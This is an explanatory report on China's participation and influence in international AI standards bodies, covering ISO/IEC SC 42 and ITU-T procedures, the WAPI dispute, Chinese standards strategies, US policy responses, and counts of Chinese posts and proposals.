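# China's influence in international AI standards bodies

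## How international AI standards are made and how they could give a country power

Committees of three Geneva organisations write international standards for artificial intelligence (AI): the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. An international standard is an agreed technical document that is voluntary unless a law, contract or purchaser requires it. China has greatly increased its part in this work over the past two decades, and observers disagree about what it gains. Several US commissions and some analysts say China is running a campaign for power over the technology, which the United States and its allies must organise to counter. Other analysts say China takes part as any large economy would, or that it has less influence on the finished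 texts than people might expect from its level of participation.

Much of the disagreement is about procedure. A country gains from writing a standard only if its experts can get their text through a committee and the published text then changes what people buy, build or pay.

### What an AI standard contains

The best-known AI standards cover management practices and terminology, unlike technical standards for plugs or radio signals. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management system standard. It lists what an organisation that develops or uses AI should have in place, such as clear responsibilities, a procedure for assessing risks, and records that an auditor can check. It does not prescribe how to build a model. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it complies. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning" for use in other standards, and contracts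 and laws can also adopt its definitions.

Both come from SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), the joint committee for AI standards that ISO and IEC set up in 2017. Such documents take years to produce. According to the meeting notes of its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 created an advisory group on an AI management standard in October 2019, approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020 and approved the project plan in October 2020, about three years before the standard was published. Over the same period, SC 42 took on projects about data quality, the life cycle of AI systems and the robustness of neural networks.

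### From proposal to publication in SC 42

Each country takes part through a single national body. The United States is represented by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, and China by the Standardization Administration of China, a state body. Participating members of SC 42 are required to vote. Observers receive the documents and may comment on them, but they vote only on late drafts.

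The *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) describes how new work items are proposed and approved. A proposal can come from a national body, the committee's own secretariat, another committee, the central management of ISO or IEC, or an outside organisation in the closest form of liaison (for SC 42 these include the ITU, the European Commission and the OECD). The proposer supplies a first draft, or at least an outline, and nominates a project leader. The participating members then vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks. The proposal passes if two-thirds of those voting approve it and enough of the approving members promise experts for the work. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five must do so. A "no" vote counts only if the member gives a reason.

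The experts draft the text in a working group, where they act in a personal capacity and proceed by consensus. SC 42 appoints the convenor who leads the group for up to three years at a time. The national bodies then have at least eight weeks to comment on the draft, and the committee must respond to every comment. There may be several rounds of comments. The chair decides when the members have reached consensus, which ISO and IEC define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". The leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but may go ahead if the attempt fails.

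All national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote formally on an enquiry draft, which passes only if two-thirds of the participating members' votes favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes oppose it. If the committee then makes technical changes, it normally puts a final draft to a six-week vote with the same thresholds for approval. A project lapses if it has not reached this last stage within 36 months, unless it gets a single extension of up to a year.

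These thresholds limit what one country can do. China has one vote, like every other member, however many experts it sends. It needs two-thirds of the members to pass a text and allies to block one. An active member probably gains its advantage earlier, by writing the first draft and supplying the project leader, because everyone who joins later starts by amending that draft.

A committee's officers have discretion over its procedure, and in SC 42 the senior officers are American. ANSI holds the secretariat, according to ISO's page for the committee, and Wael Diab of the United States, who has been chair since the committee was founded, serves until the end of 2027. Nobody may chair a committee for more than nine years in total, but the secretariat nominates the successor, whom the parent committee must approve by a two-thirds majority. In late 2024 the convenors of the five main working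 groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. All these officers must set aside their national positions while they serve, but outsiders cannot easily check whether any of them do, including the American and Chinese officers.

Delegates who represent different countries can also work for the same company. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), an Australian report, gives the hypothetical example of an American company with offices in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney, which could pay its staff to sit on several countries' delegations at once.

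### How the ITU differs

The members of ITU-T, the standards branch of the ITU, include governments as well as companies and other organisations that pay a fee. Its work happens in study groups, to which members can submit as many documents, called Contributions, as they like. These range from proposals for new standards to corrections. A telecoms company with a large standards department can therefore submit dozens under its own name, whereas in SC 42 it would have to go through a national body.

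The ITU usually approves standards, which it calls Recommendations, without a vote. According to its *Standards approval*, once a study group agrees that a draft is mature, the secretariat posts it online for four weeks. If the draft receives no comments beyond editorial corrections, it becomes a Recommendation. Otherwise, experts revise it and the secretariat posts it for another three weeks. If comments persist, the draft goes back to the study group. Companies and governments have equal standing throughout. The ITU introduced this process in 2001 and estimates that an average standard now takes two months, down from around four years in the mid-1990s. Drafts with policy or regulatory implications must go through a slower, traditional process.

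Under the fast route, silence counts as consent, so a member that opposes a text must notice it in time and object. The United States Studies Centre treats ITU-T as an outlier among standards bodies partly for this kind of reason, citing participants who complained of weak procedures and of committees receiving too many "low-quality proposals". Exovera's *A New "Great Game"?* (2022), a study for the US government's standards agency, found that China makes heavy use of "non-competitive opportunities for participation" in ITU-T, and that no single country is as dominant in ISO. But easy approval also makes a Recommendation less valuable to the member that proposed it, since a proposal may pass unopposed either because other members agree with it or because they don't intend to use it.

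### What a standard can do for the country behind it

Patent royalties are a well-known benefit of shaping 5G standards. A phone has to use the signalling methods in the standard to connect, so if a company holds a patent on one of those methods, known as a standard-essential patent, every phone maker needs a licence. ISO and IEC include patented material in their standards only in exceptional cases, for technical reasons. They ask the patent holder to offer licences worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and the holder and licensee negotiate the price.

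Most of SC 42's output gives patent holders little to license. A company can assign responsibility for risk, or use a term as ISO/IEC 22989 defines it, without infringing a patent. Royalties could become important where separate machines have to exchange data in one exact form, such as a format for compressing neural networks, or where a standard prescribes a single test method. ITU-T has more room for such standards because it works on networks. Applying the 5G argument to AI as a whole would require identifying which standards would involve patented technology.

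Lower compliance costs are a more plausible gain. When a committee adopts a design that one firm already uses, its competitors have to redesign their products and it does not. The closest AI equivalent is a firm whose risk and documentation procedures already resemble ISO/IEC 42001. The saving is probably modest, since rewriting procedures costs less than redesigning a chip. ISO and IEC also expect their management system standards to follow a common structure, which limits how closely a standard can match one firm's or country's existing practices.

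World Trade Organization (WTO) rules can bring a voluntary standard closer to an obligation. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim. A regulation that follows such a standard is also harder to challenge as a disguised trade barrier. A WTO committee has adopted six principles for judging which standards count as international, including transparency, openness and consensus, and ISO and IEC say their procedures safeguard these principles. The rule has limited reach for AI because it applies only once a government decides to regulate, contains an exception, and covers goods, while companies sell much of their AI as an online service.

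Governments can require a standard faster through purchasing than through regulation, because no parliament has to pass anything. If a ministry in an importing country writes a standard into its tender, suppliers must comply or lose the sale. This works well for AI, because a tender can require a 42001 certificate or a particular ITU-T Recommendation as easily as a type of cable. Any exporting country can use this method. The United States Studies Centre suggests that Australia and the United States could help standards bodies in their regions bring international standards into government purchasing. But the standard's effect is hard to separate from that of a low price or a cheap loan, since the ministry might have bought the same equipment anyway.

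Of the ways standards could give a country power, control of definitions and metrics fits SC 42's work best. If a legislator copies the definition of "AI system" from ISO/IEC 22989, its drafters have helped decide which products the law covers. If a committee chooses one method for measuring a neural network's robustness, products that do well on that method look safer than their rivals. SC 42 has also backed a request to make ISO/IEC 22989 free, which should make its text easier to copy. But a single country would struggle to skew a definition unnoticed, because every national body can read the draft and object, and the editor who drafts it must follow the working group's instructions.

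### WAPI

China tried several of these routes in the 2000s with WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), a security method for wireless networks that competed with the one in Wi-Fi. *WAPI* (Gao 2008) reconstructs the case from documents and interviews. In 2001 the Ministry of Information Industry formed a group to write wireless standards, with Huawei, Lenovo and Founder among its members. The group was working on a real problem, since cryptographers had found serious weaknesses in Wi-Fi's encryption. The government published WAPI as a national standard in May 2003, and that November it announced that wireless equipment that did not comply could not be made, imported or sold from 1 December. It also treated the encryption algorithm as a state secret and gave it to only eleven Chinese companies, so a foreign manufacturer had to reach an agreement with one of them, which might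 well be a competitor.

Intel and Broadcom resisted the mandate, and US industry groups raised the matter with their government. In March 2004 the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice-premiers. Chinese manufacturers were also not ready. Only Founder had obtained certification by April, and its access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi. That month China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely, and the United States promised to ease some export restrictions in return.

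China then took WAPI to ISO and IEC. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese representatives for a meeting in Orlando, and the Chinese delegation later walked out of meetings in Frankfurt and Prague. In March 2006 the national bodies voted on WAPI and on 802.11i, the improved Wi-Fi security standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional association. By Gao's count, 8 of 30 countries supported WAPI and 24 of 31 supported 802.11i, while InformationWeek put support at 22 and 86 per cent. On either count, WAPI fell far short of the two-thirds it needed.

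Some national bodies objected that they could not rule out a backdoor in a system whose algorithm they had not seen, and that WAPI was incompatible with 802.11i, at a time when IEEE put the number of 802.11i-capable devices above 200 million. China blamed IEEE's lobbying, and some other members also remarked on how intense it was. State backing was not enough to get a closed design through an international ballot, but the visa refusals and IEEE's lobbying meant that the vote was not a clean test of technical merit. The result did not bind China, whose national body later declared that it would not adopt 802.11i into Chinese national standards, citing security loopholes.

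A second attempt began in 2009, after China had declassified the algorithm. In a January 2010 ballot, a majority voted in favour, with the United States and Britain the main opponents, according to the Linux kernel project's documentation. WAPI became a work item but went no further, and China withdrew it in late 2011.

WAPI did better in China. In 2005 the government told its purchasers to give priority to domestic wireless technology, and from 2009 it required phones with wireless networking to support WAPI. Iwncomm, which owns WAPI patents, sued Apple. Yiu's *China: Iwncomm v Apple* reports that a Shaanxi court awarded Iwncomm RMB 142.8 million (about $21 million), most of it at RMB 3 for each of 47 million phones, and that the Supreme People's Court upheld the sum in December 2022. Apple owed the money because of a rule about phones sold in China, and the award did not depend on the ISO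 vote. If ISO had approved WAPI, Iwncomm could also have sought royalties in other countries where it held patents and manufacturers chose to use WAPI.

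## What China's plans and US warnings say

Just over six years after China withdrew WAPI, its government commissioned China Standards 2035, a study of the country's whole approach to standards. American warnings about Chinese influence later relied heavily on the study and often treated it as a finished plan, though it was a research project and the official strategy that followed differs from it in important ways.

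### From research project to official strategy

The Standardization Administration of China and its parent ministry gave the study to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which launched it on 1 March 2018. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, the academy was to finish by the end of January 2020 and then advise the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet. The study covered the aims of standards strategy, the structure of China's standards system, standards for economic development, and the integration of military and civilian standards.

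By December 2019 the researchers had visited more than 20 provinces and discussed strategy with foreign standards bodies, including ANSI (SESEC, 2019). In their draft conclusions, they recommended that China take a larger part in writing international standards and work more closely with Belt and Road countries, Europe and other regions. They also proposed to simplify China's domestic system by keeping only national and association standards and dropping the other three kinds (sectoral, local and enterprise).

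The China Standards 2035 project held a meeting at the academy on 15 January 2020, according to Finadium's *China Standards 2035 are the “real key” to Sino-US tech competition*, which reproduces a translated Chinese article. In March 2020 the Standardization Administration of China, in *2020年全国标准化工作要点* (2020), its list of tasks for the year, told officials to form a group to draft a national strategy. The group was to consult widely and draw on the project's results. The Central Committee and the State Council published the strategy in October 2021 as the National Standardization Development Outline. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post, *China Standards 2035*, misses the distinction between the research project and the strategy, describing the project as a blueprint "published at the end of 2020".

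*Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* (Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson, 2021), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that ministries and local standards bureaus strongly resisted some of the project's recommendations because they expected to lose their power to set standards. The researchers wanted to drop sectoral and local standards, but the ministries kept at least the sectoral ones. By July 2025 China had published 53 sector standards for AI, alongside 83 national ones, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). The dispute makes it harder to read the project as the agreed plan of a single, coordinated state.

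### What the 2021 Outline asks for

China's *National Standardization Development Outline* (2021), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets mostly domestic targets. By 2025, the average national standard should take less than 18 months to develop, and China should have more than 50 "innovation bases" for technical standards. Standards should come equally from the government and the market, rather than mostly from the government, as before. The Outline also names AI, quantum information and biotechnology as fields for standards research.

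One target that bears directly on China's influence abroad is for the "conversion rate of international standards" to exceed 85 per cent by 2025. The phrase refers to international standards that China has turned into domestic ones. Sheehan and colleagues describe it slightly differently, as the share of China's standards that match international ones. On either definition, China can raise the figure by adopting standards that foreigners wrote. It can also persuade ISO or IEC to accept a Chinese standard, then count the domestic and international versions as matching without changing the domestic one.

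The first route would be a concession to foreign companies. Sheehan and colleagues note that in the 1990s and early 2000s, China deliberately kept some of its standards different to keep foreign products out. WAPI had that effect. *China National Standardization Development*, from the US government's International Trade Administration, lists greater domestic adoption of international standards among the Outline's goals. According to CSET's *14th Five-Year Plan Spinoffs*, a follow-up plan of December 2021 also aimed to align national standards with international ones so that Chinese companies could compete better abroad. But Sheehan and colleagues expect other governments to suspect the second route. They put little weight on the percentage itself, because officials can easily manipulate what counts as an international standard or as alignment.

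China's market regulator reported an international standards conversion rate of 88.9 per cent at the end of 2025 and said China had led the writing of 285 international standards that year, 26.7 per cent more than in 2024 (The Star, *China's international standards conversion at 88.9%*, 2026). At a press conference on manufacturing, the regulator gave totals of 4,210 international standards adopted and 532 led by China (SESEC, *SAMR Press Conference on Manufacturing*, 2025). These are official figures, and some of the adopted standards may have begun as Chinese proposals. Even so, China adopted about eight standards for every one it led, a ratio it could not have reached mainly by exporting its own standards.

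### The plans for AI

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which is under the industry ministry, published white papers on AI standardisation in 2018 and 2021. The papers surveyed existing standards and proposed a framework for the ones China still needed. In 2020 five government bodies issued similar guidelines, which called for preliminary research on more than 20 key standards by 2021 and an initial system of AI standards by 2023.

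The industry ministry and three other bodies replaced these with new guidelines in June 2024. CSET's translation, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), lists three targets for 2026: more than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies applying and promoting standards, and participation in at least 20 international standards. The last target is modest because China could meet it without changing the text of any standard. A country participates in an SC 42 project by sending an expert, and China had 106 experts registered with SC 42 by mid-2025.

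Most of the 2024 guidelines concern Chinese industry. The ministries want standards for using AI in product design, on production lines and in customer service, and for applications from farming to finance. They also want standards for chip instruction sets, programming interfaces and neural network compression. A company could earn royalties from exact formats like these. The guidelines encourage Chinese companies to write international standards jointly with companies elsewhere in their supply chains, but set no international target for any of these technologies.

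China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in July 2025, is aimed at other countries. It supports developing AI standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC, particularly on safety, industry and ethics. The plan is broad and does not specify which standards China wants.

China's national committee mirroring SC 42, for which CESI provides the secretariat, gave the clearest statement of what China wants from SC 42 at its annual meeting in Beijing in July 2025. The group responsible for international work said it would submit more proposals to SC 42 and turn Chinese standards into international ones. It also wanted leadership roles in AI governance, trustworthiness and data. Other groups planned to complete a China-led SC 42 document on the risks of generative AI and to promote international standards for "embodied" AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). The committee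 as a whole planned to seek international adoption of its AI benchmarks, including ways to evaluate artificial general intelligence, and adoption by SC 42 would give China some control over how AI is measured.

The same group put faster adoption of international standards first in its plans. It had already adopted SC 42's standards on AI terminology and management systems. Some of its colleagues' ambitions were well ahead of their progress. SESEC found that experts on embodied AI still disagreed about the scope and definitions of their domestic drafts. An active national body would normally seek to make more proposals and hold more leadership posts, and the United States already holds SC 42's chair and secretariat.

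### The case for alarm, from Horizon Advisory to the commissions

Horizon Advisory, an American consultancy, did much to publicize China Standards 2035 abroad. In a 2020 opinion article, published by Inter Press Service as *China's next plan to dominate international tech standards*, the firm called the project "an industrial plan to write international rules". It argued that the project would succeed Made in China 2025, the government's programme for advanced manufacturing, and shift the focus from making goods to setting the terms on which everyone makes, trades and uses them. The firm acknowledged that China had yet to publish the details, but considered the intent "already evident" from two years of planning and from the Standardization Administration's task list for 2020. The list supports the claim that China wanted more influence, but the strategy had not yet been drafted, so the list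 could not show what it would contain.

Some Chinese writers described the contest in similar terms. The article that Finadium reproduces calls standards a "struggle for dominance of international rules". It also says Chinese media had paid little attention to the task list before it attracted interest abroad.

Naomi Wilson of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), an American association of global technology companies, replied in *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination*, published before the Outline appeared. She called such proclamations "part inspirational, part aspirational, and part chest-puffing propaganda". In her view, the government wrote them largely to motivate Chinese companies. She argued that committee experts accept a proposal only by consensus, and that companies then choose whether to use the standard. She conceded that some Chinese proposals were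 very good, but said that others were weak and that the government's payments rewarded quantity.

Wilson was right that setting a target for leading more committees does not produce good proposals. Her claim that international standards are not "required rules, laws, or even norms" is too strong, because regulators and purchasers can require compliance with them. ITI's members have a commercial interest in keeping standards bodies open and governments out of them. In 2020, she and Horizon Advisory were both judging a strategy that did not yet exist.

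Others extended the argument from industry to security and political values. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund, described the contest over future networks as one between democratic and authoritarian models of the internet. In March 2020 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, held a hearing on China's promotion of alternative norms and standards. One witness, Ray Bowen of the research firm Pointe Bello, linked Chinese standards to the Belt and Road programme and to "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between the armed forces and industry. He had grounds for both links: China Standards 2035 had a section on military and civilian standards, and its researchers recommended closer work with Belt and Road countries. But unifying military and civilian standards is a domestic reform and provides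 little evidence of what Chinese experts propose in Geneva.

*The China Model* (2020), in the Commission's annual report that December, discussed technical standards as part of a larger argument that the Party wants a new world order with China at the top. It recommended that Congress create an interagency committee of senior officials on technical standards. The committee would identify the standards that mattered most for security and competitiveness, coordinate the government's work on them, and deal with companies and allies. The committee could not have directed the US vote in SC 42, because that vote belongs to ANSI.

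The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on AI and national security, published its final report in March 2021. Chapter 15, *A Favorable International Technology Order*, describes a five-part challenge from authoritarian states to the "global technology order". Standards appear in only one part, which concerns the threat to the unity of democratic allies as a bloc able to shape norms and standards. The others concern market share, dependence on Chinese infrastructure, and the use of digital tools for repression.

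The Commission wanted the State Department to lead an international strategy for science and technology. A new Emerging Technology Coalition of allies would coordinate policy in seven areas. The first was standards, which were meant to support "democratic values" and secure, reliable technology. The Commission also asked for dedicated funding and a national plan that would cover ways to shape international technical standards, as well as foreign aid, development finance and export controls.

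Such a coalition could help if allied countries had been missing drafts or failing to send experts. It would help less if SC 42's members came to see votes as tests of loyalty. The Special Competitive Studies Project supports the same approach, but this adds little independent evidence because the Commission's chair, Eric Schmidt, founded the project in 2021 to continue the Commission's work and hired the Commission's executive director to run it.

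The Carnegie analysis appeared that October, once the Outline was available. Sheehan and colleagues thought that much of the Outline needed no response from other countries. They write that companies elsewhere use standards mainly to make products compatible and comparable, while China also uses them to upgrade its industry, by setting requirements high enough that manufacturers have to improve. This could backfire if officials set a standard too early and tie Chinese companies to technology that soon goes out of date.

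They still expected Chinese representatives to become more active in many more international standards bodies, because a strategy from the central government usually sets off a burst of activity as officials try to prove themselves and companies look for subsidies. They took seriously reports that Chinese participants had been forced to vote for Huawei's proposals, though they did not know how common this was. They advised governments to find out where such abuses were happening, press for tighter voting procedures and help their own companies take part. They warned that excluding Chinese researchers or companies would backfire. LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021), a Dutch report for European readers, likewise concluded that people had asserted the risks more often than demonstrated them.

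### From open participation to countering China

US policy moved gradually towards the commissions' view. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published a plan for government engagement in AI standards. It left industry in the lead and called for agencies to coordinate better, support research and public-private partnerships, and engage with other countries. The Biden administration also relied on the private sector in its 2023 strategy for standards in critical and emerging technologies, but it accused "strategic competitors" of trying to tilt the system for military-industrial and authoritarian ends. It proposed increasing research funding, widening participation, training more people and defending fair procedure. NIST's 2024 plan for global engagement on AI standards was more technical, with priorities such as terminology, measurement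 methods and the labelling of AI-generated content.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more confrontational. It included a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and objected to Chinese companies' role in setting surveillance standards. It directed the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in such bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence. It also criticised the ITU, the OECD and other organisations for burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. The administration therefore wanted to limit what these bodies did as well as China's influence over them, and its distrust of them may make it harder to justify sending more people there.

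Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, urge Washington to play a larger role. They argue that if other countries adopt China's approach to AI, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models, while American companies will face higher costs and political dilemmas. They also worry that cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights will entrench Chinese standards as they spread. They cite a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank as evidence that these standards reflect the Party's preferences. The benchmark tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial questions.

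Wong and Fedasiuk's argument covers much more than technical standards. China's rules on what a chatbot may say are domestic regulation, and a foreign company can use a Chinese model without any committee's approval. The benchmark shows what Chinese evaluators care about at home, and would become evidence of influence over international standards if a body such as SC 42 adopted it. Wong and Fedasiuk accept that China's engagement may have been "more performative than substantive", but they think China would still gain diplomatically, particularly in developing countries. That is plausible, and the gain would not depend on the content of any standard.

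OpenAI joined the call for American leadership in September 2026, for a different reason. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, is mainly about AI systems that take over more of the work of developing their successors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the company wants shared ways to measure such progress, rules for when a person must review automated research, and a common system for reporting incidents. The standards would not be licences, and each government would decide whether to make them law. Two weeks earlier, Lehane (2026) had written for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the United States needed credible standards at home before it could lead abroad.

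This work would take place largely outside the Geneva bodies. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it takes part in SC 42, but its proposal would work through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and build on safety institutes in ten other countries, which do not include China. OpenAI did not rule out Chinese involvement in principle. In May, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, on a worldwide organisation that China could join. Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026) reports that Washington was exploring talks with China on AI when OpenAI made its proposal in September. OpenAI says the standards should not favour particular companies or countries, though it has an obvious interest in how governments measure its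 own models.

These documents are good evidence that China wants to submit more proposals, hold more leadership posts and have its standards used more widely, and that this worries the US government. Neither the Chinese nor the American documents can establish that China has changed an AI standard. That would require comparing its experts' proposals with the standards the committees published, and checking who then used those standards.

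## What counts of posts and proposals show

Committee records show what Chinese experts do in Geneva more directly than strategy papers, because they list who holds each post and, at the ITU, who submitted each document. Exovera, a subsidiary of a US defence contractor, carried out a study for NIST that Congress had ordered in the defence authorisation act for 2021. The study's figures end in 2021 or mid-2022, so they are out of date, but they cover ITU-T in detail and separate AI from other technologies.

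### What researchers can count

Exovera's researchers had to piece together much of their data, taking ITU membership from archived copies of its website and Contributions and work items from its online records. The ITU shows the public only basic details of a Contribution, such as its title and sponsors, and keeps the full text for paying members. It also removes the names of editors and supporters from the finished Recommendation. Outsiders can therefore count what Chinese companies submitted but cannot check how much of it was included in the finished Recommendations.

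ISO reports how many posts each country holds, but not who wrote a standard or how members voted on it. For ISO drafts, Exovera relied on sources such as working groups' presentations and Chinese media reports. Chinese participants want credit, and sometimes a subsidy, for leading a standard, so their announcements probably overstate their role.

Nationality is also hard to assign. The ITU assigns a company to the country of its headquarters, but counts Futurewei, Huawei's American subsidiary, as a US company. The United States Studies Centre cites research suggesting that Huawei and other Chinese companies initially hired experienced Western practitioners to represent them. Counting by passport instead of employer would miss these people.

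### China's share of ITU-T's work

Chinese organisations sponsored or co-sponsored 448 Contributions to ITU-T's study groups in 2012 (29 per cent of the total) and 1,055 in 2021 (53 per cent). American organisations submitted about 150 to 250 a year throughout this period. Exovera's annual figures show that China's share stayed between 32 and 37 per cent from 2013 to 2018, and that most of the increase came in the next three years. Part of the increase in China's share came from a fall in Contributions without a Chinese sponsor, from about 1,110 in 2012 to about 920 in 2021, judging by the percentages.

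The United States Studies Centre cites another dataset with a similar result, in which Chinese companies' share of ITU Contributions rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 55 per cent in 2021. The number of Contributions is a poor measure of influence, though, because a correction counts as much as a draft standard.

Work items are a better unit, because each should lead to a standard or report, but China's share depends heavily on whether items with no named backer are counted. ITU-T had 2,766 work items in progress between 2017 and 2022, and Chinese organisations backed 646 of them, or 23 per cent. However, 1,774 items had no named backer. Chinese organisations backed 65 per cent of the remaining 992.

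Both percentages are correct. The lower one counts every item without a named backer as one China did not back. The higher one covers only items with a named backer, so it describes ITU-T as a whole only if those without one are similar. If members often leave the field blank, China's true share could be from 23 to 87 per cent. Exovera also estimates that the chance that China backed a new item rose from 60 per cent in January 2017 to 78 per cent in January 2022. That estimate must refer to items with named backers, since the share of all items is far lower.

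Backing an item takes little effort, because any number of members can add their names. Seven Chinese organisations each backed more than 100 items, led by Huawei with 274. Together they gave 1,344 endorsements, more than twice the number of items with any Chinese backing, so they often endorsed the same items. ETRI, a South Korean research institute, backed 185.

ITU-T recorded only two of the 2,766 items as "not approved", though it discontinued or carried over some others. Exovera concludes that backing more items in effect means getting more approved. That is true of the number of documents, but ITU-T approves drafts so easily that a higher number does not mean greater value.

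China's share is largest among the most numerous posts. ITU-T's study groups divide their work into topics called Questions, each led by a rapporteur. From 2017 to 2021, 56 of the 81 Questions had a Chinese rapporteur or associate rapporteur. Over the same period China chaired two of the 11 study groups, as did Japan and South Korea, and in the next period it chaired one. 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker* reports that China heads the most study groups, which does not fit either count. China's representation has still grown greatly since 2001–2004, when, according to SESEC, it had three rapporteurs and one vice-chair, while the United States had 60 rapporteurs and 22 chairs and vice-chairs.

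China is prominent in ITU-T's work on AI. In the 2022–2024 period, 11 of 19 AI work items had a Chinese editor, and most of those 11 had no editors or backers from outside China. At the end of 2024, the ITU merged its multimedia group, which had handled the Question with the most AI items, into a new Study Group 21. ITU's *SG21* lists Noah Luo of Huawei as chair for 2025–2028, with vice-chairs from countries including Britain, India and Japan.

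### Posts in ISO and SC 42

The United States Studies Centre counted 21 Chinese secretariats and convenorships in ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, the third-largest total after Germany and the United States. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84 per cent of these posts in 2023, while China held roughly 11 or 12 per cent. The OECD's share is reassuring only if its members work together, and German, Japanese and South Korean companies often compete with one another.

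| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| ISO secretariats, 2012 to mid-2022 | 51 to 76 | 119 to 92 |
| ISO convenorships, 2012 to 2021 | 75 to 226 | 534 to 421 |
| ITU members, 2012 to mid-2022 | 16 to 106 | 114 to 118 |

*Source: Exovera*

Most of China's new ISO posts are convenorships. At the IEC, China had 15 secretariats in 2024, up from six in 2012, but Germany had 38 and the United States 27.

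The Studies Centre also compared posts with each country's patents in force and its output of scientific and engineering papers. China held fewer posts than either measure would predict, and European countries held more. This suggests that China's rise in ISO followed the growth of its industry and research, and that its share of posts still lags behind that growth. But the Studies Centre acknowledges that Chinese subsidies may inflate the country's patent and paper counts. The comparison also covers everything ISO does, from shipping containers to food safety, so it is weak evidence about AI.

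SC 42 is the better test of China's influence on AI standards, and China's role there was small when Exovera studied it. Five of the committee's 32 work items, or 16 per cent, had a Chinese editor, compared with 58 per cent of the AI items in ITU-T. One of the five also had an American editor, and three were in Working Group 5, on computational methods, the only group China then led. Exovera concluded that China was not particularly influential on AI in ISO.

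By December 2025, China led two of SC 42's five working groups, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). It had gained the group on data, which an American, Wo Chang of NIST, led at the time of Exovera's study.

Chinese experts had by then led six published SC 42 documents and were leading five more. The six appear to include all five drafts in Exovera's count, so Chinese-edited projects do get finished. China's share of published work would be about a tenth, based on the 59 SC 42 standards that ISO's page for the committee links to the UN's development goals. Only two of the six are full standards, one on data quality and one on knowledge engineering. Two are technical specifications, which are more provisional, and two are technical reports, which describe a subject without setting requirements. One of the five documents still in progress looks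 like a broader edition of one of those specifications.

### The claim of 78 standards

China's market regulator gave a much larger number, 78, on 24 November 2026. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) quotes Sun Wei, a deputy department head at the regulator, as saying that it had led 29 general standards, on subjects such as data governance and security. Sun said it had also coordinated 15 technical bodies in developing another 49 for particular sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing.

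Eleven months earlier, China's own committee for SC 42 had claimed 11 documents there, finished and unfinished. Unless that number has grown several times over, most of the 78 must come from other committees. This is plausible, because Chinese experts have also been active in SC 42's parent committee. Every convenor and secretary of its working group on smart cities up to 2022 had been Chinese, and Chinese researchers have led projects on speech and emotion in its work on user interfaces. Xinhua does not name the bodies, but the count may leave out ITU-T, because the regulator represents China in ISO and IEC while the industry ministry represents it in the ITU.

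It does not define "led" either. Exovera found that the Standardization Administration of China's annual forms ask committees to report the standards they led separately from those they took part in. But "led" could refer to the country that proposed a project, the project leader or one of several editors. CESI, which runs China's committee for SC 42, said in a white paper that China led SC 42's big data vocabulary standard, with Huawei in charge of the project. That standard is missing from the list of six published documents that SESEC took from the committee's 2025 meeting. Perhaps the committee left it out because the work began in another group, but the two Chinese accounts of the same field still give different totals.

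Totals also depend on whether they count proposals, drafts or published standards. Compass Lexecon's *China’s Evolution in International Standardization* reports 1,337 Chinese proposals to ISO and IEC as of 2022, but 368 Chinese-proposed standards published by the IEC as of 2021. In its announcement, the regulator also highlighted guidance on the risks of generative AI, which it called the first international proposal of its kind and said China had developed jointly with several countries. SC 42 was still drafting that document under Chinese leadership in December 2025, so if it is one of the 78, that total includes drafts.

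Leading a project may guarantee little control over its content. Experts from Alibaba Cloud who contribute to the same document are also drafting a Chinese national standard on the subject. SESEC reports that they planned to borrow the international document's framework but change so much of the technical content that the Chinese text would not count as an adoption. One of them said the international specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China. If China had been able to write its own preferences into the international document, its experts would have had less to change.

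### The top posts at the ITU

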